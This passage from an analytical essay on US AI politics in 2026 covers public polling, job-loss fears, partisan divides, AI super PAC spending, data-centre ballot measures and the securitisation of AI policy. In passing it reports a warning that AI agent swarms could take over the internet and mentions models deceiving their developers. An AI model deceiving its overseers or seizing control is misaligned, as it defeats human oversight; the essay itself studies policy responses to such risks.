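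It is hard to say how much of this the incidents caused. Some bills predate them, and the elections will also change which party controls Congress in January. But all three of these bills included a power to block models, which had barely featured in federal proposals a year earlier. Hashim and colleagues credit the past few months with turning vague statements about AI into concrete drafts. That matters in Kingdon's theory, because drafts written after one incident are ready to use after the next one.

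Congress was angry that week, but mainly at Nvidia. Members of both parties attacked Jensen Huang in a series of hearings over chips that may have gone to China through another company. They had an executive to question in person about the chips but not about the break-ins, or at least Congress hadn't treated the break-ins that way.

### Whether 2026 was a fair test

People who expect incidents to lead to restraint can reply that these were too small. The published accounts report no deaths from the break-ins. Programmers know Hugging Face well, but few other voters have heard of it, and much of the news came from companies' own reports, weeks after the events. Birkland's theory would not predict a major law from harms like these. If this reply is right, 2026 shows that minor incidents get an issue discussed and improve the available proposals, but it doesn't show what a major incident would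 do.

The reply is a good one, but accepting it weakens the case for relying on warning shots. Warning shots were appealing because they would be small enough to survive and early enough to act on. If Congress acts only after mass deaths, the world might get only one such warning, or the first event large enough to prompt action might already be beyond anyone's control. Even a large disaster does not guarantee quick action. COVID-19 was vastly larger than anything AI did in 2026, yet action on gain-of-function research took five years, partly because people disagreed about where the virus came from. The most useful incident would be both large and unmistakably the fault of an AI system, but nobody can count on one happening.

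It is also too early to conclude that Congress won't act. Congress took almost 17 months to enact a law after the Exxon Valdez spill, even though the culprit was obvious. At that pace, a law responding to the Hugging Face break-in would arrive in December 2027. If the new Congress has passed nothing by then that can stop or delay a model, despite already having drafts, Soares's pessimism will look much better supported than it does now. If Congress passes one of those drafts but delays most of its powers by 18 months, Barnett will have been right that governments respond, but the powers may still come too late.

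## Whether public worry and job losses become political pressure

The House of Representatives left Washington in September 2026 without voting on AI safeguards. In a poll of 2,140 American adults taken within days by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% wanted it faster (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The margin of error was 2.9 points. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought AI was developing too fast.

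Legislators can safely ignore a majority like this if few of its members vote on the issue. People care much less about AI than the size of the majority suggests.

### What people say they want

The size of the majority depends on the question. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026.

| Poll | Dates | Sample | Question | Result |
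|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Jan 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly? | 59% yes |
| CBS News/YouGov | Sept 16–18 | 2,051 adults | What should AI companies do about the speed of development? | 43% slow down, 12% stop |
| Quinnipiac | Sept 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Should companies slow or stop until someone can evaluate safety? | 47% slow down, 30% stop |
| AP-NORC | Sept 24–28 | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% yes |
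| Economist/YouGov | Oct 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly? | 71% yes |

CBS News and Quinnipiac asked similar questions about AI about a week apart. Support for stopping was 12% in the CBS News poll and 30% in the Quinnipiac poll, which described a stop lasting only until safety could be evaluated. The samples differ, so the wording may not explain the whole gap, but people seem much more willing to accept a stop that has a purpose and an end.

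Support for a halt also depends on the alternatives. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove their systems safe. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June survey in which 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. They preferred a temporary ban on more powerful systems to having no rules by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%. The institute also wants regulation, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, although the second result does not help the case for a ban. Standards need not delay training or release, so a legislator could give most voters the policy they prefer without adopting a policy brake.

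### Where "eight in ten" comes from

A common claim is that about eight in ten Americans want more AI regulation. The article *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) repeats it without naming a poll. The claim most likely comes from a 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% wanted safety rules even if they slowed development. Gallup ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. Public Citizen (2026), a campaign group, gives the shares by party as 88% of Democrats and 79% of both Republicans and independents.

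Gallup found that 80% of respondents favored maintaining rules on AI, but this is a weaker demand than adding rules, and Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% must have wanted both the rules and the lead. Public Citizen reports that 72% favored "more regulation" of the AI industry in a 2024 YouGov survey.

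Other polls could also be the source of the claim. In May 2026, about eight in ten voters put protecting the public interest ahead of innovation, according to Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026). Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports the result closest to support for a policy brake. In that July survey of 1,690 adults, 80% supported giving the federal government authority to block a risky AI system.

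### Whether worry has grown with the technology

Barnett's argument implies that public concern should rise as AI improves. The best test is a question the Pew Research Center has asked repeatedly since 2021, about how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel. The figures below, from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), show the share who are more concerned than excited.

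| Year | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% |

Nearly all of the overall rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT became famous. The total has barely moved since then, though models have improved enormously. Concern has climbed steeply among adults under 30 but fallen among people aged 50 to 64, which has kept the total nearly flat. Pew interviewed 3,488 adults for the latest wave between June 22 and 28, before the July break-ins, with a margin of error of 1.8 points.

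In a second series, from Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026 (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Neither series shows alarm rising steadily as AGI gets closer. Greater use of AI hasn't reassured people much. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% of Americans had used it to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% a year earlier.

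### How much people care

Every month Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets them answer in their own words. In Gallup (2026), a survey of 1,200 adults from July 1 to 19, 28% named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration and 11% the cost of living. Less than half a percent gave an answer in the category closest to AI, "advancement of computers/technology".

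That share had not risen above 1% in any month since January. The July survey ended before most of the summer's break-ins became public, so it can't show whether they changed voters' priorities. Economic worries stayed common, with 38% of Americans naming an economic problem in August and 31% in September, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*.

It is hard for any issue to score high on this question, since most people name only one or two problems. In July, only 1% named abortion, yet few American politicians would think they can ignore it. Abortion has organized groups on both sides whose members vote on it, and an issue with a small but committed following can matter more than one that most people mildly care about. The Gallup question can't show whether AI has such a following.

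The same data show how quickly priorities can change. War in the Middle East rose from under half a percent in February 2026 to 8% in April. Immigration rose from 10% in January to 20% in February, then fell to 11% by April. AI could rise as fast after a serious incident, but Congress might have only a few months to act before attention moved elsewhere.

Worried voters also have no obvious party to reward. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

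### Fear of job losses and measured losses

Worry about jobs might turn general unease about AI into an issue that decides votes. Pew found that 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup asked about the next 10 years and found that the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 73% to 79% in one year.

People worry less about their own jobs than about the job market as a whole. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 70% expected fewer job opportunities but only 30% feared that AI would make their own job obsolete, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026). Both figures had risen since April 2025, from 56% and 21%. In another survey, reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 25% were very worried about job loss, 26%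 somewhat, 25% slightly and 24% not worried.

Measured job losses are much smaller than these fears suggest. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan discuss figures collected by the journalist Derek Thompson. US unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. The Next Web (2026) reported more than 96,000 technology job cuts by about the middle of the year. That total includes layoffs for any reason, whether a company replaced workers with AI, had hired too many people, or wanted the money for data centres.

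National averages can hide losses in one group. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records to compare workers of different ages in the same occupations. After generative AI became widespread, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in those occupations held steady or grew. This fits the growing worry among young adults, although a relative decline for one age group doesn't show how many jobs AI has destroyed.

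Kapoor and Narayanan explain why job losses may come slowly. Before a new capability affects employment, someone has to build a product around it, companies have to reorganize their work, and regulators may have to approve it. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, mass unemployment will lag well behind the most capable models. Companies could then build AGI while unemployment was still normal, before job losses had created pressure for a brake. If AI instead replaced workers as quickly as it improved, the pressure would come sooner, but voters and legislators would have less time to turn it into law.

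### What displaced workers ask for

Automation has affected elections before. In *Political Machinery* (2018), Frey, Berger and Chen found that support for Trump in 2016 was higher in American local labor markets with greater exposure to industrial robots. They estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if robot exposure had not grown in the years just before the election. But Trump had campaigned on trade and immigration, and his victory led to no limits on robots.

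Perhaps those voters blamed the wrong cause. Baobao Zhang tested this in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), using three survey experiments in which she told American workers how automation was affecting jobs. The information convinced them that automation was a threat but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, found that Spanish workers who worried about new technology wanted policies that would slow technological change, but found little evidence that they wanted more compensation from the government. This is the best evidence that job fears could lead people to demand restraint, though the survey was about technology at work, and most of the workers thought its effects were positive.

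Slowing the use of AI at work is different from slowing the development of frontier AI. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, fears that self-driving trucks will take his job. Congress could protect him by requiring a human in every cab, but companies could still train larger models. Retraining would help him find other work without slowing AI development. A tax on companies that replace employees with AI would make replacing them more expensive and could pay for benefits, but it would target the use of models rather than their development.

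Such measures could still slow frontier AI development indirectly. If taxes or workplace limits cut AI companies' income enough, investors would have less reason to pay for the next generation of data centres. A modest tax probably wouldn't do this, especially while investors expect much larger profits later. As Futerman warns, coalitions built around jobs may also ignore companies' internal systems.

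Politicians also have reasons to prefer the gentler measures. Retraining gives them something to announce in their districts and angers almost nobody. About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to make protecting workers a high priority, and a politician can claim to be doing that without restricting frontier AI.

### Whether warnings of catastrophe change minds

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people for *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more.

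The experiments are evidence against critics' fear that talk of extinction would crowd out problems such as bias and disinformation. They are weaker evidence about policy brakes, because a person can become more worried without supporting a pause or voting for a candidate who promises one. Zhang's participants also accepted the warning but kept their policy views, which is a reason for caution. But a few headlines in a survey are a much weaker stimulus than months of news about real incidents, so a small effect in an experiment would not rule out a large one in politics.

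In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). The same respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk. So for roughly half of them, more warnings would have to overcome worry about rival countries as well as disbelief.

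### Broad but shallow support

All this support could be shallow in two ways. It might disappear when people hear the costs, or people might keep it but never act on it. The evidence on the first possibility is mixed. The 80% in Gallup's poll accepted slower development, and Balara (2025) found in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that eight in ten voters in December 2025 preferred careful development to rapid progress aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. Swartz (2026) found in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority still wanted stricter rules when told that China might take the lead. But the Politico poll suggests the opposite, and support for American AI weapons rose from 39% to 53% when Gallup asked people to imagine other nations building them first.

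The second objection is harder to answer. In Gallup's July survey, almost nobody named AI as the country's main problem. Barnett expected that officials might act without voters demanding it, and broad but shallow support could be enough for them to do so. A president who blocked a dangerous model would probably meet little public resistance, at least at first, but a senator who let an AI safety bill die would probably lose few votes, unless job losses or a disaster gave people a more personal reason to care.

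## Party divisions and unusual coalitions

In the AP-NORC poll, more people said they trusted neither party on AI than chose either one. Voters without a partisan view of an issue often adopt one once politicians take sides. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that most people rely on politicians and commentators to judge complicated policies for them. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a study of attitudes to immigration, reviews research that found such cues work best when the issue is complex, when people know little about politics, and when the message resembles what they already believe.

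AI is complicated enough that it should be easy to polarize. Once voters associate a position with the other party, a politician who shares it risks losing the next primary. Party leaders may also prefer a dispute they can campaign on to a deal that gives both parties credit. A policy brake that most voters would accept could then fail because of who proposed it.

### How environmentalism became partisan

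In 1990, more than 70% of both Republicans and Democrats wanted the US government to spend more on the environment. Over the next 20 years, Republican support fell steeply, while Democratic support hardly changed. Jeffrey Heninger, who studied this history for the research group AI Impacts, thinks the split was avoidable.

AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* blames much of environmentalism's partisanship on campaigners' decisions to ally themselves with Democrats, above all Al Gore, and neglect rising Republicans. *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a summary of the same research, notes that Republican politicians were still receptive in the early 1990s. As late as 1995, only one conservative think tank regularly promoted climate scepticism.

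Environmentalists and their allies also backed proposals that were easy to attack. A tax proposed in 1993 fell on energy in general instead of greenhouse gases and exempted favored industries. Negotiators agreed on the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, months after the Senate had unanimously rejected a treaty like it. Heninger blames fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks more than environmentalists, but he wrote for activists, who can only change their own behavior.

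Partisanship made environmental policy harder to pass and easier to reverse. Congress passed most of the major environmental laws between the 1960s and the 1980s. Presidents could still act alone, but their successors reversed their decisions. Barack Obama negotiated the Paris climate agreement, Donald Trump withdrew the United States from it, and Joe Biden rejoined.

In two 2011 polls of swing states, Republicans and Democrats with less education had similar views on climate change, but among people with more education, Democrats were more worried and Republicans less. Barnett's argument relies on evidence of danger making politicians more willing to act, but if AI becomes partisan first, the same evidence could push the parties apart.

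Heninger warns against relying too much on one case, and his explanation may be incomplete. *A review of why did environmentalism become partisan* asks whether the choices that started the split also kept it going, and why Heninger didn't discuss the broader anti-academic trend among Republicans. If that trend was the main cause, better alliances might not have helped much.

AI shares several of the conditions he describes. Majorities in both parties want rules, most people know little about the details, and a rich industry can pay for a campaign against regulation. Republicans were also less supportive of regulation than Democrats from the start. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found this gap among local policymakers in 2022 and 2023. The gap was narrowing, however, and by 2023 most of the Republican policymakers supported government regulation.

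The AI industry is divided over regulation, and some of its members fund campaigns for stricter rules. Prominent Republicans are already demanding limits on AI, so campaigners have allies on the right.

### Who wants what

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts the people shaping AI policy into six factions, including a "Tech Right" of investors and "MAGA Populists" who distrust large technology companies. The table uses somewhat different groups to show separately what each group wants and whether it would slow frontier AI.

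| Group | Main demand | Attitude to slowing frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Progressives | Less power for AI companies, fewer data centres | Sanders and Casar want to pause advanced development; others care more about costs and corporate power |
| Populist Republicans | Protection for children, workers and state powers | Some support a ban on superintelligence; others put the lead over China first |
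| Unions | Job security and a say in how employers use AI | Seldom their main aim |
| Religious groups | Protection of human dignity and work | Some leaders support a ban on superintelligence |
| Child-safety campaigners | Rules for chatbots and other products children use | Mostly outside their concerns |
| AI safety groups | Binding rules for frontier developers | Central, but they disagree about pauses |
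| White House | Growth and an American lead | Opposed in general, though it blocked two models in June |
| Investors | One light federal law that overrides state laws | Opposed |
| Free-market groups | Few rules of any kind | Opposed |

Some of the alliances are surprising. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) pairs the socialist senator with Trump's former strategist. In October 2025, Bannon signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Vatican on AI, also signed it. Pope Leo XIV has said that he chose his name partly because AI threatens human dignity and labor, as industrialization did in the time of Leo XIII.

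More of these groups can agree on opposing data centres than on limiting training. Someone worried about higher electricity bills can join a campaign against a data centre without any view on superintelligence. A training limit would do little for that person, since a company could fill the same building with chips that run existing models for customers. An AI safety group, however, might accept that result.

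The disagreement extends beyond tactics to what the problem is. According to Gage, AI populists on the left object to who controls AI rather than to the technology itself. Much of their objection would disappear if a public agency built the same model, but people who fear losing control of AI would be just as worried. Unions are divided as well. Teachers' unions help fund the Guardrails Alliance, which attacks candidates who take AI industry money, while construction unions have welcomed the jobs that data centres bring.

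### The 2025 moratorium

This loose coalition faced its first large test in 2025, when Republicans in Congress put the ten-year ban on state AI regulation that Abiri discusses into a budget bill. Some House members hadn't noticed the ban when they voted. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she would have voted against the bill if she had known about the ban.

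Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that the ban would undo a law her legislature had just passed to protect children. Paxton complained that Texas legislators would have to wait two years to respond, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Seventeen Republican governors also opposed the ban.

Senator Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal broadband money, which helped it fit the rules for a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Cruz to cut the ban to five years, but soon withdrew her support because she thought it still left children and artists exposed. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

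Senators agreed less than that margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once the compromise had collapsed. Democrats opposed the ban, so four Republican defections would have been enough to defeat it, and the other Republicans had little reason to join the losing side.

The vote preserved the states' power to regulate AI but didn't itself slow AI. A senator could support it to protect children, country singers or states' rights, because the coalition only had to agree on removing one clause. To pass a policy brake, its members would have to agree on what companies must stop doing, and the groups in the table want very different things. The vote didn't settle the dispute over state laws either. Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, describes Trump's continued push for Congress to override them.

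### The money in the midterms

In the November 2026 elections, super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates, fought over AI in both parties. Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

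*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Gage gives $72.3 million from a different tracker. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the two industries together spent $250 million, including $170 million from cryptocurrency groups. That leaves about $80 million for AI, which is consistent with the $79 million figure.

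The $79 million figure is reasonable for super PAC spending on congressional races but probably far too low for everything these networks spent on politics. Leading the Future launched with about $100 million and ended with just over $20 million, so it alone may have spent around $80 million. Yet in Gage's count, the whole investor-backed side spent only $27.9 million on federal candidates. State races, staff and issue advertising could account for some of the gap, and the $100 million may have included pledges.

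By Gage's count, safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million, well above the total for investors opposed to regulation. Not all of that money necessarily supported policy brakes, since safety rules need not slow AI development. Most voters who saw the ads wouldn't have learned about those rules either. Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, observes that the two largest networks mostly avoided mentioning AI in their ads.

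Much of the money went to a single Democratic primary. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and co-author of the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a lower combined figure of $21.3 million, or 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

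Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so a supporter of regulation won despite Leading the Future's spending against Bores. The spending may still have made other legislators nervous about writing AI laws, which is one purpose of such spending. But Bores had more super PAC money behind him than against him, so his defeat is poor evidence that the industry can buy elections.

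Both networks spent much less in the general election than in the primaries. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He attributes this to the public's growing dislike of AI. Another possible reason is that primaries have fewer voters, so the same spending can have more effect.

### Data centres on the ballot

Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a CNBC report on 41 local ballot measures in ten states that would restrict data-centre construction in different ways. The side opposing development won all except the one in Harwood, North Dakota.

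The ballot measures are better evidence of cross-party feeling than any congressional race, because they had no party label. Almost 20 were in Ohio, which Trump won three times. But opponents of data centres are most likely to get a measure onto the ballot where they are already well organized, so these places may not be typical.

The results also provide little evidence about voters' views on AI safety. Voters were worried about electricity costs, land use and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). Heninger found that local issues make it easier to build unusual partnerships, partly because national leaders haven't told people which side to take. Local victories may therefore be hard to turn into national policy, and a developer refused by one town can look for another.

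### AI and the swing against Trump

Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026) thinks anger about data centres helped them (*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Annie Andrews won a Senate seat in South Carolina after calling her Republican opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". Graham had received more support than any other candidate from groups that want AI to advance quickly. In Texas, Democrats won races for senator and governor after opposing a tax exemption for data centres and calling for a moratorium on building them (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

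But Republicans were likely to do badly anyway. Since the Second World War, the president's party has lost House seats in every midterm except those of 1998 and 2002. Republicans lost about 40 House seats in 2018, in Trump's first term, when hardly any voters were thinking about AI. Democrats flipped slightly more than 40 in 2026. A swing of that size could have happened without AI as an issue, although AI could still have decided individual races.

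Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication had records favorable to AI. This is little evidence that those records hurt them unless Republicans who kept their seats were less likely to have similar records. Many of the losers also represented closely divided districts, where the party would expect its first losses in a bad year.

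AI populist groups appear to have a perfect record. Gage reports that all six candidates Tomorrow Together targeted lost, as did all five that the Guardrails Alliance targeted in the general election. Both groups targeted Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, so they targeted ten candidates in total, nine of them Republicans. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency groups had spent more than $64 million to help Husted, so his defeat was at least as much a setback for them as a win for the AI populist groups.

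Public First's results are more informative because it backed candidates of both parties. The Democrats it backed won, and most of the Republicans lost. If support for AI safeguards had been decisive, it should have helped the Republicans too. The candidates ran in different districts, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that party mattered much more than AI policy.

AI may have been important to most voters but the main reason for almost nobody's vote. An NBC exit poll found that 56% considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI was the main reason for only 1%. When Buchanan asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, his respondents named AI companies and data centres, along with health insurers and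 drug companies.

AI may therefore have affected the election mainly by adding to older complaints about prices and powerful companies. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at the same Newsweek event that voters felt the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, and that they weren't angry about one particular thing AI had done.

### Whether the parties are separating

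The parties are so far most clearly divided over data centres. Newsweek scored every member of Congress from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster) on five AI topics. The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Members of Congress have split by party on the subject that united voters in local ballots. If Zaller is right that voters take cues from political elites, voters could divide along the same lines.

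Campaign money is also splitting along party lines. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, found that groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats. Groups favorable to AI had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, so they were still courting both parties.

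*‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders seemed reluctant in September to take up AI as an issue. The party's potential presidential candidates have become more outspoken. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) cites research showing that posts about technology on X by 21 of them had nearly quadrupled since the start of the year. Republicans are caught between worried supporters and a president who has embraced the industry. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has been among the loudest in demanding state regulation.

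Polls conflict on which party voters prefer on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports that a September New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small advantage, while a YouGov poll the same month gave one to Democrats. The parties' voters do differ on China. Goddard notes that in the Politico poll, Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep the American lead.

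AI is starting to become partisan in Congress and in campaigns, much more so over data centres than over safety. Some campaigners want to speed this up. Gage describes AI populists as trying to make Democrats the party that stands up to the AI industry. Heninger's most important advice is instead to keep allies in both parties. Public First tried that in 2026, but most of the Republicans it had supported lost in the swing against Trump, leaving fewer of them to work with.

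Partisanship probably hurts the chances of a federal brake at least until January 2029, when Trump's term ends. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Democrats can't do this alone. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right, a brake that has to wait for a Democratic president could easily come too late.

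If AGI takes longer, a committed party could be useful. In 2022, Democrats passed the largest climate law in American history without a single Republican vote, a counterexample to Heninger's pessimism. But Republicans cut back much of it in 2025, in the budget bill that had originally included the AI moratorium. Democrats had also used the budget process to avoid the 60-vote requirement, and a ban on training AI models would be difficult to pass that way because it has little to do with the budget.

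States are different because one party often controls the whole government. Partisanship could give Democratic governors and legislators more reason to adopt brakes, even as it makes a national brake less likely. The new Congress will include Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat who campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. He will need Republicans willing to agree with him publicly to come close to passing a federal law before 2029.

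## What happens when AI becomes a security matter

A president who considers an AI model a danger to national security can stop it without the votes of 60 senators. The June 2026 block on two Claude models took only a letter from the Commerce Department. But officials can also cite national security as a reason to remove rules that constrain developers, so whether they tighten or loosen controls depends largely on what they think the danger is.

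### How an issue becomes a security matter

The best-known theory of securitization comes from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They asked how somebody persuades others to treat something as a threat, whether or not it is one. A speaker, usually a leader or senior official, claims that something valuable, such as the state, will not survive unless people act at once. If the relevant audience accepts this claim, the speaker can justify measures that would normally be unacceptable, such as bypassing the legislature or acting in secret.

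When someone presents an issue as a threat to national security, Buzan and his colleagues call it a "securitizing move". The move succeeds only if the audience accepts it and the government could then defend taking exceptional measures, even if it takes none. It is more likely to succeed if the speaker has authority or describes a danger people already fear. The three scholars generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, where opponents can argue back.

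Dario Amodei's essay of September 12, 2026, looks like a securitizing move that failed to persuade Trump, who controls most of the exceptional powers. According to Garekar, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He wanted outside scrutiny, negotiations with China and a joint slowdown. Trump called the idea a hoax and said that robots were not going to take over the world.

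The theory works less well when officials act in secret, because it is hard to say who the audience is. The French scholar Didier Bigo argued that security professionals turn things into security matters largely through routine work, such as keeping lists and running checks, and much less through speeches. His account fits 2026 at least as well as the theory does, because nobody tried to persuade the public before the Commerce Department sent its letter.

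Another explanation for exceptional measures is more mundane. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that ordinary American policymaking can be blocked at so many points that acting alone looks like the only way to get anything done. If so, officials may use security law mainly because it is available to them.

### Which threat officials name

If the named threat is a rival country pulling ahead, the obvious remedy is to remove whatever slows American companies. Abiri criticizes this reasoning. Naming AI itself as the threat instead implies restraining whoever is building it, including American companies.

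In 2026, American officials acted mostly on a fear that falls between these two, that a rival would get hold of an American model. The rival is still China or Russia, but building a better model faster gives it more to steal or misuse, so the natural response is to restrict access to the model.

| Named threat | Example from 2026 | Natural response | Effect on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival gets ahead | Trump's "Whoever wins AI, wins" | Fewer rules | Speeds up development and release |
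| A rival uses an American model | Commerce's letter to Anthropic | Restrict access | Delays release, leaves training mostly alone |
| The AI itself | Sanders and Casar's bill | Limits on training, a treaty | Slows development |

Treating AI as a security matter therefore generally speeds up training when the perceived threat is a rival state and slows it when the threat is AI itself. But fear of a rival can also lead to strong restrictions on releasing AI systems.

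### From safety to security

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023) treated national security as one concern among several, listing it in its opening alongside fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and weaker competition. Biden still relied on a security law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, to make companies report on their largest models. In October 2024 he signed a memorandum that made the US AI Safety Institute, a small body within the Commerce Department, the companies' main contact for voluntary testing. It also required the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities.

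Both leading safety institutes changed their names in 2025. On February 14, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's work changed somewhat less than its new name suggests, since it still studied how people might lose control of AI.

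On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center's tasks included testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and looking for hidden flaws in foreign AI, though the word "security" isn't in its new name. Lutnick was narrowing the government's interest in AI to security, but he also complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

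The Trump administration was loosening export controls at the time. In January 2025, the Biden administration had extended them to advanced models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Trump's Commerce Department dropped that rule in May 2025 because it "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Thirteen months later, the department used export controls to shut off access to entire models.

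Trump signed his order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme in which developers can show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before giving other trusted partners access. The NSA's director decides which models count, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A model would not qualify for being dangerous in some other way, such as deceiving its developers.

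Some officials had talked publicly about an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order*. Trump's executive order rules this out by stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days with each model, but some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

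### Whether civilian agencies lost ground

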